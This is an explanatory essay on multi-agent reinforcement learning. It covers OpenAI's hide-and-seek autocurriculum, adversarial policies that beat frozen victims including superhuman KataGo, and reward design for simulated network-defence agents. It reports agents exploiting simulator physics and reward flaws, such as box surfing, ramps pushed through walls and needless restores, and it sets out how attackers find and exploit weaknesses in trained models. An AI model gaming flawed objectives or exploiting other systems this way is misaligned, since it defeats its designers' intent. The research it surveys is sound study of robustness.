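*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes six strategies that appeared one after another as OpenAI trained two teams of agents against each other at hide-and-seek. The agents found ways to hide and seek that nobody had planned, some of which relied on flaws in the simulated physics.

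One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see objects and each other only within a 135-degree cone, and only if nothing blocks the view.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Any agent that strays too far outside the play area gets −10. Agents get no direct reward for using boxes, ramps or locks.

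The agents learned by self-play, with one policy network controlling both teams, although each agent acted on its own observations and memory. The training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how far each update can change the policy. It maximises the average of

min(ℓA, clip(ℓ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

A is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, and ℓ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ℓ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time, raising that above 12% brings no further gain until the next round of updates. The agents discounted future reward by only 0.2% per step, so a reward 96 steps away still counted for about 83% of its value. The hiders could therefore learn to prepare before any reward arrived.

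### Six strategies in turn

| Strategy | Games played by then | What made it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run, seekers chase | Early in training | Hiders lose reward when seekers see them |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million | Seekers had learned to chase |
| Seekers climb in with ramps | 100 million | Seekers could not move the locked boxes |
| Hiders lock ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million | Seekers relied on ramps to get in |
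| Seekers ride boxes to the shelter | 380 million | Hiders left some boxes loose and the locked ramps climbable |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | 458 million | Seekers needed a loose box to ride |

These counts are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which reports box riding slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

To ride a box, a seeker drags it next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box while standing on it, moves it to the shelter and jumps in. Hiders can prevent this by locking every box, but their reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking every box. Extra hiders helped, but three hiders locked only 36% more boxes than one.

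An autocurriculum is a sequence of problems that learners set one another. The term comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). The paper illustrates the idea with a one-player version of the board game Go, where the aim is to surround as much territory as possible. With no opponent, the player can put stones all along the edge, and there is nothing more to learn. In hide-and-seek, getting over a shelter wall became a problem only once the hiders had started building shelters.

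The sequence of stages depended on a varied arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and used one hider and one seeker, training produced only two stages, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. Training also never reached the fourth stage when each update processed too little experience.

### Which strategies were exploits?

The researchers had hoped for tool use, and the first four strategies did not surprise them. They had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box riding was unexpected but "exciting".

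Box riding works because the simulator lets agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they are on the ground. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across a room by pulling on it. Baker and colleagues seem to have been ambivalent about box riding. They count it among their six strategies, but their discussion also lists it with the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. They left it in the game, so the hiders had to find a countermeasure. Letting agents push themselves only while standing on the floor would probably have prevented box riding.

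The researchers did fix another exploit. Early versions of the arena had no boundary, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. Hiders grabbed a movable wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then added walls around the arena and the −10 penalty for leaving it, which cancels out the reward from ten steps of successful hiding.

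Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win, whereas Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of exploits, reports that hiders learned to run endlessly "in rare cases". Both could be right if hiders learned the strategy in only a few training runs but always won once they had learned it.

Both teams also exploited the walls. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. In the simpler quadrant environment, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside the arena. This penalty discourages pushing a ramp out but doesn't fix the faulty physics.

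Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of a flawed environment. They put endless running in the second group because the hide-and-seek researchers changed both the reward and the arena to stop it. This is a bit arbitrary, since the reward penalty alone might have been enough. A more useful test is whether the reward measured what the researchers wanted. In all these cases it did, because a hider behind a moving wall is hidden and a seeker on a box can see the hiders. The mistake was in what the environment allowed, as it was when the tic-tac-toe network crashed its opponents.

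### Why hiders took the ramps away

The hiders got no explicit reward for locking up the ramps, but they had an incentive to do it because the reward was zero-sum. Whatever lowered the seekers' reward raised the hiders' by the same amount.

If seekers with a ramp get into the shelter halfway through the 144 scored steps and keep the hiders in view from then on, each hider gets 72 − 72 = 0. If the seekers have no ramp and never get in, each hider gets 144 and each seeker −144. Locking the ramp therefore raises each hider's reward by 144, minus whatever the hider could have achieved in the time this takes. Hiders lose little by using the preparation phase for this, since the seekers cannot move and no reward is given during it.

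In Gathering, removing a rival was worthwhile only under some conditions, such as when apples were scarce. In a zero-sum game, a team has a reason to take away any tool that helps its opponents, unless it has something better to do. A designer could have predicted this from the reward alone, but would have needed to know about the flaw in the simulator to predict that a ramp would go through a wall.

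In a variant of the game, two seekers tried to collect 50 pellets of food. They gained a reward of 3 for each pellet, and the three hiders lost 3 whenever a seeker collected one. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders that went near the arena's walls. The hiders trapped the seekers in every version, though the penalty changed how they did it. Without the penalty, they learned the trap in half the training that the original setup took, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long as in the original setup, and the hiders pushed the seekers with a long box so that they could stay away from the walls.

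Trapping the seekers and locking away the ramps are both instrumental harm, though they are also good play in a game. The food game is closer to the lead race, because its designers defined the hiders' reward as the negative of the seekers' reward. In ordinary hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward depends on whether they are visible, and depriving the seekers of a ramp matters only because it keeps them out. Neither tactic is goal misgeneralisation, since both earned high reward in training.

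### Did the agents learn general skills?

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with training that rewarded novelty. In the main version of this training, an agent had no opponent and received a reward of 0.1/√N the Nth time it reached a given situation, so the reward fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

The results depended on what counted as a new situation. When only the boxes' positions counted, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. They moved boxes much less when the count also included the boxes' rotation and velocity, or everything the agents could observe. One likely reason is that almost any small movement then produces a new situation. A second method, which rewards agents for situations that a neural network predicts badly, did slightly better than counting when both used the full set of observations.

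Competition has an advantage over rewarding novelty because nobody has to choose which kinds of novelty matter. The comparison is less convincing as a measure of skill, since it recorded how far agents and boxes moved. OpenAI also reports that novelty-seekers moved objects in a "seemingly undirected fashion" while hide-and-seek agents built recognisable shelters, but only the hide-and-seek agents had a use for shelters.

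The transfer tests are more informative. Baker and colleagues replaced the final layers of the trained agents' networks and trained the agents further on five new tasks. They compared them with agents that had previously been rewarded for finding novelty and agents that started from scratch.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
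| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than novelty-trained agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, with the same final score |

The last result is surprising because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of games learning to build shelters. Agents from the first stage of training, before any tool use, also did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. The later stages seemed to improve memory and navigation, though. On the task of locking a box and returning, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first.

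Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were tied to the game and hard to reuse. The agents did cope with small changes to it, and their reward fell only gradually when the researchers added more ramps, boxes or hiders than in training. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work trains agents for one niche or for solving unfamiliar problems, and this evidence suggests that it mostly trained them for the niche.

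These tests measured skills rather than goals. Researchers could test for goal misgeneralisation by putting the hiders in an arena with food and no seekers, and checking whether they keep locking ramps instead of eating.

### Repeating the experiment

Several groups have reproduced the early strategies. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, used the original settings on a system that spreads training over thousands of processors, and reached the ramp-locking stage up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported. With the same computing power, doubling the size of the arena almost doubled the time needed to reach that stage. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let agents fly and still saw chasing and fort building. They complain that poor documentation makes such work hard to replicate.

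Other researchers changed the positions from which games start. In *AutoDIME* (2022), a second learner chose the starting positions of the boxes and ramp in a version of the quadrant environment. One run went through all four of the environment's stages. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), Chen, Xu and colleagues restarted games from earlier situations in which the agents' estimates of future reward were changing quickly or disagreed. Their agents went through the same four stages with half the experience ordinary self-play needed.

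Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a game in which a player scores only by winning n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row. Between two perfect players, a run of ten wins happens once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 games, so a learner that always starts at round one rarely gets a reward. If it practises the last round first and works backwards, the experience it needs grows only in proportion to n.

Nobody reported box riding in these experiments, so the evidence for the last two stages comes from OpenAI alone. The lack of further reports is no reason to doubt the original result, which Baker and colleagues saw in several versions of their arena, because Mei and colleagues measured progress only up to the fourth stage, and in the quadrant environment hiders can pull the only ramp into their room, which leaves seekers no way onto a box.

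*AgentGarten* (2026) replaced agents that learn from scratch with a pretrained AI model. In each game, one hider prepared the arena and then one seeker took its turn. Each saw only computer-generated images from its own viewpoint and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its attempts and wrote notes for its next games. Hiders were building shelters from panels by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth (at most 50 games).

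The paper warns against directly comparing this efficiency with the 25 million and 100 million games of the original, since the model had already learned about ramps and walls. Its training data may also have included accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which received wide coverage. An arena with unfamiliar objects, or with physics that no published experiment has used, would better test whether such a model can invent a strategy.

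## Opponents that win by making a trained player fail

Both hide-and-seek teams kept learning, so each could fix a weakness after the other had exploited it. An adversarial policy is an opponent that trains against one player that has stopped learning, and searches for behaviour that this player cannot handle.

Freezing the player, which researchers call the victim, makes the attacker's task much easier. Because the victim's policy no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of its environment and train with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. The attacker needs to play against the victim many times, but it doesn't need access to the victim's network weights.

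### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In the games, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, or two wrestlers each try to stay standing longer than the other. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps and received a reward only at the end of each game, which was positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

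The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The attacker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. The attacking goalkeeper also never stood up.

To test whether the runner was reacting to what it observed, the researchers replaced its information about the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, but the attacker could almost never beat it.

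| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The attacker's strange posture only partly explains its wins. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp beat the runner and the wrestlers less than 1% of the time, so the attacker must have found something more specific. But in the penalty game they won 30% to 50% of the time, so an attacker needed less skill to do well there.

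A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacking wrestler knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Two other victims lost only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than they lost to ordinary opponents. Gleave and colleagues counted a fall before any contact as a loss, whereas the original rules made it a draw, so the wrestling results may overstate the attacker's success.

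The attack worked much less well when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the attacker then controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes, 15 joint positions instead of 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Training the runner further against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the attacker lost its skill against the ordinary blocker, while one that trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker somewhat more often than before. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

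### Measuring the weakness

An adversarial policy gives an estimate of its victim's exploitability. In an even game such as rock-paper-scissors, a player's exploitability is the highest average score that any opponent could get against it.

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An opponent's average score depends on its reply:

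- Always paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- Always rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- Always scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

The best reply is always paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. Against opponents that choose at random, it breaks even, so its score would not show that it plays rock too often, however many games it played.

An attacker may not find the best reply. One that chose paper half the time and rock the other half would gain only 0.05, which would show that the exploitability was at least 0.05. Any trained attacker's gain is likewise a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so a better attacker might win even if this one loses.

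### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so a stronger player might be harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

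The attacker started with a random network and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, territory counts for nobody if it contains stray enemy stones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The trick depends heavily on the computer rules, because human players would normally agree to remove hopeless stones before scoring.

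The researchers therefore stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They then trained a second attacker against this version, and it found a way to capture a large group of KataGo's stones.

| KataGo's visits per move | Second attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
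| 4,096, without it | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Although the last two rates come from few games, more search clearly helps KataGo but does not make it safe.

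If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a fair match as 0, a win rate of 97.3% means the exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. The second attacker needed about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but human amateurs beat the attacker, so no single ranking of playing strength can predict all three results.

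### The mistake about encircled groups

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent captures the group by filling all of them. The attacker first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

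David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a discussion of the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between nearby points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total along the group, adding each stone's liberties in turn. The total stops at the far end of a group with two ends, but in a ring it can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again. If a ring has 6 liberties, the total reaches 12 after two laps, making the group look much safer than it is.

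Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. Editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wu also estimated that large rings at risk of capture occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a counting method that fails on them would hardly ever make KataGo lose.

The network's architecture and the rarity of rings are separate parts of this explanation, and later evidence supports the second more than the first.

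### Three defences and their results

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the problem by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with encircled groups. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

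| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encircled positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | New variant of encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| Encircled positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Attacker from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
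| Same network | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New variant of encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a new kind of mistake. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. All the other attacks in the table involve encircled groups, which vary in shape and size. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but KataGo's defences against one variant often failed against the next.

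The defences made attacks harder. The outside attacker beat the nine-round network easily at 512 visits, but the attacker's training stalled when KataGo searched more. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Defending against any fixed attack also took relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a full defence possible.

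The vision transformer tests Wu's explanation because it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. It still misjudged rings, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Convolution may make the mistake easier to learn, but it can't be the whole cause. The rarity of rings in self-play remains a good candidate.

KataGo has continued to improve since these attacks. In April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a strong new network, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a later release based on transformers. The published win rates are against networks from 2024, so they don't measure how often the newer ones would lose to attackers trained against them. The vision transformer's results suggest that changing the architecture alone wouldn't be enough to stop such attacks.

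We can learn little about this weakness from a human victory over KataGo in July 2026. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won by two games to one with a head start of two stones, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. That game was mostly a contest over territory without fierce fighting, which doesn't sound like an encirclement attack. By contrast, one of Wang's colleagues used encirclement against a KataGo program and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones.

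### Why self-play leaves gaps

In theory, self-play converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with no hidden information, such as Go, and a player at equilibrium has no weakness to exploit. The proofs assume an idealised learner that can work out the best reply to any strategy, whereas KataGo learns only from the positions that its training games reach. It could play close to equilibrium in those positions and terribly in others, and its training results would not show the difference.

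Wu's estimate suggests that training put little pressure on KataGo to fix the mistake. If dangerous rings appeared in 1 game in 1,000 and KataGo lost every one of those games, learning to handle them would raise its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An opponent that can produce a ring in almost every game can use the same mistake to beat KataGo almost every time. Similarly, the shield collector lost little reward in training because it rarely met a world without monsters.

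Self-play can also hide a mistake when the rare position comes up, because both players share it. The side that could capture the ring uses the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so it may never try. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause for this sort of reason, although they didn't test it directly. One test would be to train the same network with a different method and attack it again.

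Adding past versions of the player to training doesn't necessarily solve this. Gleave and colleagues' runner had trained against many earlier versions of its opponent, but all of those versions had learned to block by standing up. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play searches for robust strategies, not for every way of beating a given opponent.

An agent trained by self-play can have a good record against human players and still have a serious weakness. KataGo had beaten people for years before anyone trained an attacker against it. Researchers often say that self-play prepares agents for unfamiliar opponents, and *ARAC* (2025) reports that it helps policies generalise to opponents they haven't met. The paper's evidence is that later policies beat earlier ones from the same training process, which shows improvement but reveals little about opponents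 from anywhere else. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a stronger case, because its agent stayed at the top of an online strategy game's public one-on-one rankings for two months and beat the strongest humans. As with KataGo, that record doesn't rule out a serious weakness.

One alternative to plain self-play, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing population of policies and repeatedly trains new ones to beat mixtures of the existing ones. Another, DeepNash, changes the learning process so that it approaches an equilibrium, and it has worked in Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. Tseng and colleagues think either might discover encirclement and train it away, but they didn't test either on KataGo.

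Adversarial training is harder to use in cooperative games, because an attacker can make its partner fail by ruining their shared task, which teaches the partner nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a method that prevents this self-sabotage. The method found more meaningful weaknesses in trained policies and produced agents that coped better with different partners.

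### Did the victim have the wrong goal?

The victims' failures are capability failures. The runner falls over, which serves no goal it could plausibly have. KataGo's case is less obvious because it plays well on the rest of the board while losing the ring. One could say it has learned to pursue groups that look safe rather than groups that are safe.

But KataGo's mistake is better described as a false belief about how to win. Its estimate of its chances drops sharply when the capture becomes obvious, and it loses less often when it searches further ahead. If it were pursuing some other goal, more search should help it reach that goal, whether or not this won the game. KataGo also has no recognisable alternative goal, unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Its failure therefore wouldn't count as goal misgeneralisation even under the lenient test of capability, which allows a little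 extra training.

The attackers' behaviour matched their reward: they were rewarded for winning, and making the opponent fail was an effective way to win. In a zero-sum game, this harm is instrumental in the same way as locking away the seekers' ramps. Gleave and colleagues were looking for this kind of weakness, though they hadn't specified what it would look like. A designer who wanted a good blocker and got a robot lying on the floor might still call the objective misspecified in the broad sense.

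### Is a frozen victim a fair target?

One objection is that these opponents are artificial, because the attacker can play an unchanging victim as often as it likes, and few rivals in ordinary life can do that. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning strategy, and doubted whether that would count as beating Carlsen. Perhaps anyone would have an exploitable weakness under those conditions.

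Gleave and colleagues reply that freezing a trained model is normal practice. Developers of safety-critical systems often stop training a model once they have tested it, so that further training doesn't introduce new faults. An attacker who can get a copy of such a system, whether it plays Go or defends a computer network, has the access that these experiments assume.

The attacker doesn't always need a copy of its opponent to train against. The one trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Those rates are low, but both programs are superhuman and the attacker loses to amateurs. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the technique from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. A human champion might well have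 a hidden weakness too, but would probably notice it after losing to the same trick several times.

The objection is right that a victim that kept learning would be harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. The attacker would then have no fixed target, but the system in use would no longer be the one its developers had tested.

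## What network defence agents learn from their rewards

Researchers train network defence agents in simulators because an agent learning by trial and error could do a lot of damage on a working network. One popular simulated network comes from CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2, a public competition that Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*.

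The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts, or machines, in three subnets. Five hosts belong to ordinary users. The enterprise subnet contains three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet contains three hosts and the server that keeps the factory running.

The attacker starts with full control, known as root access, of one user machine and tries to reach the operational server. It takes over a host by finding it, scanning its services, exploiting a weakness to get limited access, and then escalating to root access. With root access to the operational server, it can disrupt the factory, which the simulator calls an impact. The defender can never clear the attacker's first machine. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this rule exists to prevent trivial defences.

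The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each time step, most of which combine a type of action with a target host. It can monitor the network, analyse a host, set up a decoy service to waste the attacker's time, or do nothing, which the simulator calls sleeping. It also has two ways to evict an intruder. "Remove" works only if the intruder has limited access. "Restore" resets the host to a clean state, which works even if the intruder has root access but interrupts the host's service.

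The competition used three scripted attackers. B-line is given the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving to the next subnet. The third does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat.

At each step, the defender's reward is

r = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

H and S are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers to which the attacker has root access. B is 1 if the defender restores a host, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Subtracting 1 from H leaves out the machine that the defender cannot clear. If the attacker controls that machine, two other user machines and one enterprise server, and the defender restores a host, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The best possible total is 0. The remove, analyse and decoy actions carry no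 penalty.

### How the winning defenders behaved

Kiely and colleagues report that the winning defender relied on analysing hosts and removing intruders before they could get root access, while the second- and third-placed entries made more use of decoys. They compared how often each defender chose each type of action, which doesn't show whether the actions achieved anything. The winner scored about −14 on average over 100 steps against B-line.

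Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, checked this for the first- and third-placed defenders. Removals made up about 56% of the winner's actions, but successful removals made up only 0.26%, so roughly one attempt in 200 evicted an intruder. Some 65–70% of restores were "overkill", because the milder removal would have worked on those hosts.

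The reward explains the removals fairly well, because trying to remove an intruder that isn't there earns the same reward as sleeping. The winner's low success rate doesn't necessarily mean it defended badly, since a defender that blocks most attacks has few intruders to remove. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) also found, in *CybORG++*, that bugs in the original simulator sometimes kept intrusions out of the defender's observations, in which case removing on suspicion is sensible. On a working network, though, a defender that spent more than half its time killing processes on suspicion would probably interrupt legitimate work.

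The restores are harder to attribute to the reward, because each one carries a penalty of 1 and a removal carries none. The defender may restore hosts as insurance against a failed removal, but trying removal first can still have a lower expected penalty. Suppose the defender detects an intruder on an enterprise server, and there is a one-third chance that the intruder has root access. If the defender tries a removal and it fails, the intruder keeps the server for another step and the defender then has to restore it, for a total penalty of 2. The expected penalty of trying removal first is therefore about 0.67, compared with 1 for restoring straight away.

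But if the intruder is on the operational server, a failed removal also gives the intruder time to disrupt the factory. The penalty for failure is then 12, so trying removal first has an expected penalty of 4, and restoring immediately is much better. In this example, two-thirds of the restores turn out to be unnecessary, although each was the right choice at the time. To test this explanation, we would need to know what the defender could observe before each restore.

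The winner's average score of −14 means it made at most 14 restores per 100 steps on average, so if 70% of them were unnecessary, that is at most about ten.

Neither defender seems to have learned to fight regardless of the threat, unlike the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Claypoole and colleagues observed their defender sleeping against the passive attacker, and Kiely and colleagues report that almost all entries scored a perfect 0 against it. That score alone shows only that the entries didn't restore anything, since unnecessary removals would not have lowered it.

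### Intrusions hidden within a time step

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found a blind spot in how these simulators calculate rewards. Usually the attacker acts, then the defender, and the simulator calculates the reward from the network's state at the end of the step.

Suppose an attacker controls two hosts and takes over a third. The defender restores the third host in the same step, so only two compromised hosts count towards the reward. A defender that had kept the attacker out of the third host would get the same reward, apart from any penalty for restoring. On a real network, an intruder might have copied files from that host before losing access.

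Bates and colleagues therefore scored each step by the larger of two counts:

score = max(compromised hosts during the step, compromised hosts at the end)

In the example, the score is max(3, 2) = 3. Lower scores are better.

They used this measure to compare five reward functions. Two were "dense" penalties that charged the defender for every compromised host, and one of these also charged for actions such as restoring. The other three were much simpler:

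- The positive reward gave 1 point when the network was secure and nothing otherwise.
- The negative reward deducted 1 point only in the worst situation, such as when the attacker had taken every host.
- The combined reward did both.

For each set-up, they trained 25 defenders with each reward and tested every one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

The first experiments used Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, with between 2 and 50 hosts in a line. The attacker tried to break in on 90% of steps and always succeeded unless a decoy stopped it. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained with the simple positive reward restored a host on all 100 steps and received the maximum reward of 100. Their average score was 0.90, the best possible with that order of moves, which means the attacker was still getting in on about nine steps out of ten.

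The same reward led to almost the opposite behaviour when the defender moved first. These defenders set up decoys on about 99 steps and restored a host less than once per episode, and they let in an average of only 0.27 intruders per step. The constant restoring was therefore a response to the order of moves, which is an artefact of the simulator. Restoring also carried no penalty, and the simulator had no users to notice a machine resetting at every step.

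Randomising the order made agents perform worse under every reward function, because the attacker could sometimes act twice in a row. The combined reward did best, with an average of 4.50 compromised hosts, compared with 13.24 for the dense reward that also penalised actions.

### A simple reward against the standard one

Bates and colleagues then compared the three simple rewards with the standard CAGE reward in MiniCAGE, Emerson and colleagues' faster version of the CAGE 2 network. They used B-line as the attacker. The simple positive reward gave 1 point whenever the intruder remained in the user subnet and no hosts were compromised. The negative reward deducted 1 point for an impact on the operational server.

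| Reward used in training | Average score | Score in the worst 5% | Impacts per episode | Enterprise root escalations per episode | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 1.31 | 66 |
| Simple negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 2.25 | 29 |
| Combined | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 75 |
| Standard CAGE | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 21.80 | 86 |

The simple positive reward has a small advantage in average score, and its 95% confidence interval (1.24 to 1.34) slightly overlaps the standard reward's (1.31 to 1.51). The two rewards differ more in where the intruder got to. Defenders trained with the standard reward let it gain root access to enterprise hosts 21.80 times per episode, compared with 1.31 for the simple positive reward. On the operational server, the figures were 8.12 and 0.33. Defenders trained with the simple positive reward allowed more escalations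 on user machines (20.64 compared with 4.20), but these matter less because user machines are further from the factory's controls.

Bates and colleagues think the penalties in the standard reward may explain the difference. The penalty for restoring any host is 1, the same as for losing an enterprise server for one step or a user machine for ten. The immediate penalties therefore favour restoring enterprise servers and leaving intruders on user machines, even though the attacker has to pass through user machines to reach the servers. Defenders trained with the standard reward restored enterprise hosts about 57 times per episode and user hosts 16 times. Those trained with the simple positive reward restored enterprise hosts 3 times and user hosts 63 times.

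The standard reward was also the only one of the four that penalised restoring hosts, yet defenders trained on it restored hosts most often. They may have had to keep restoring hosts because they let the intruder get so far.

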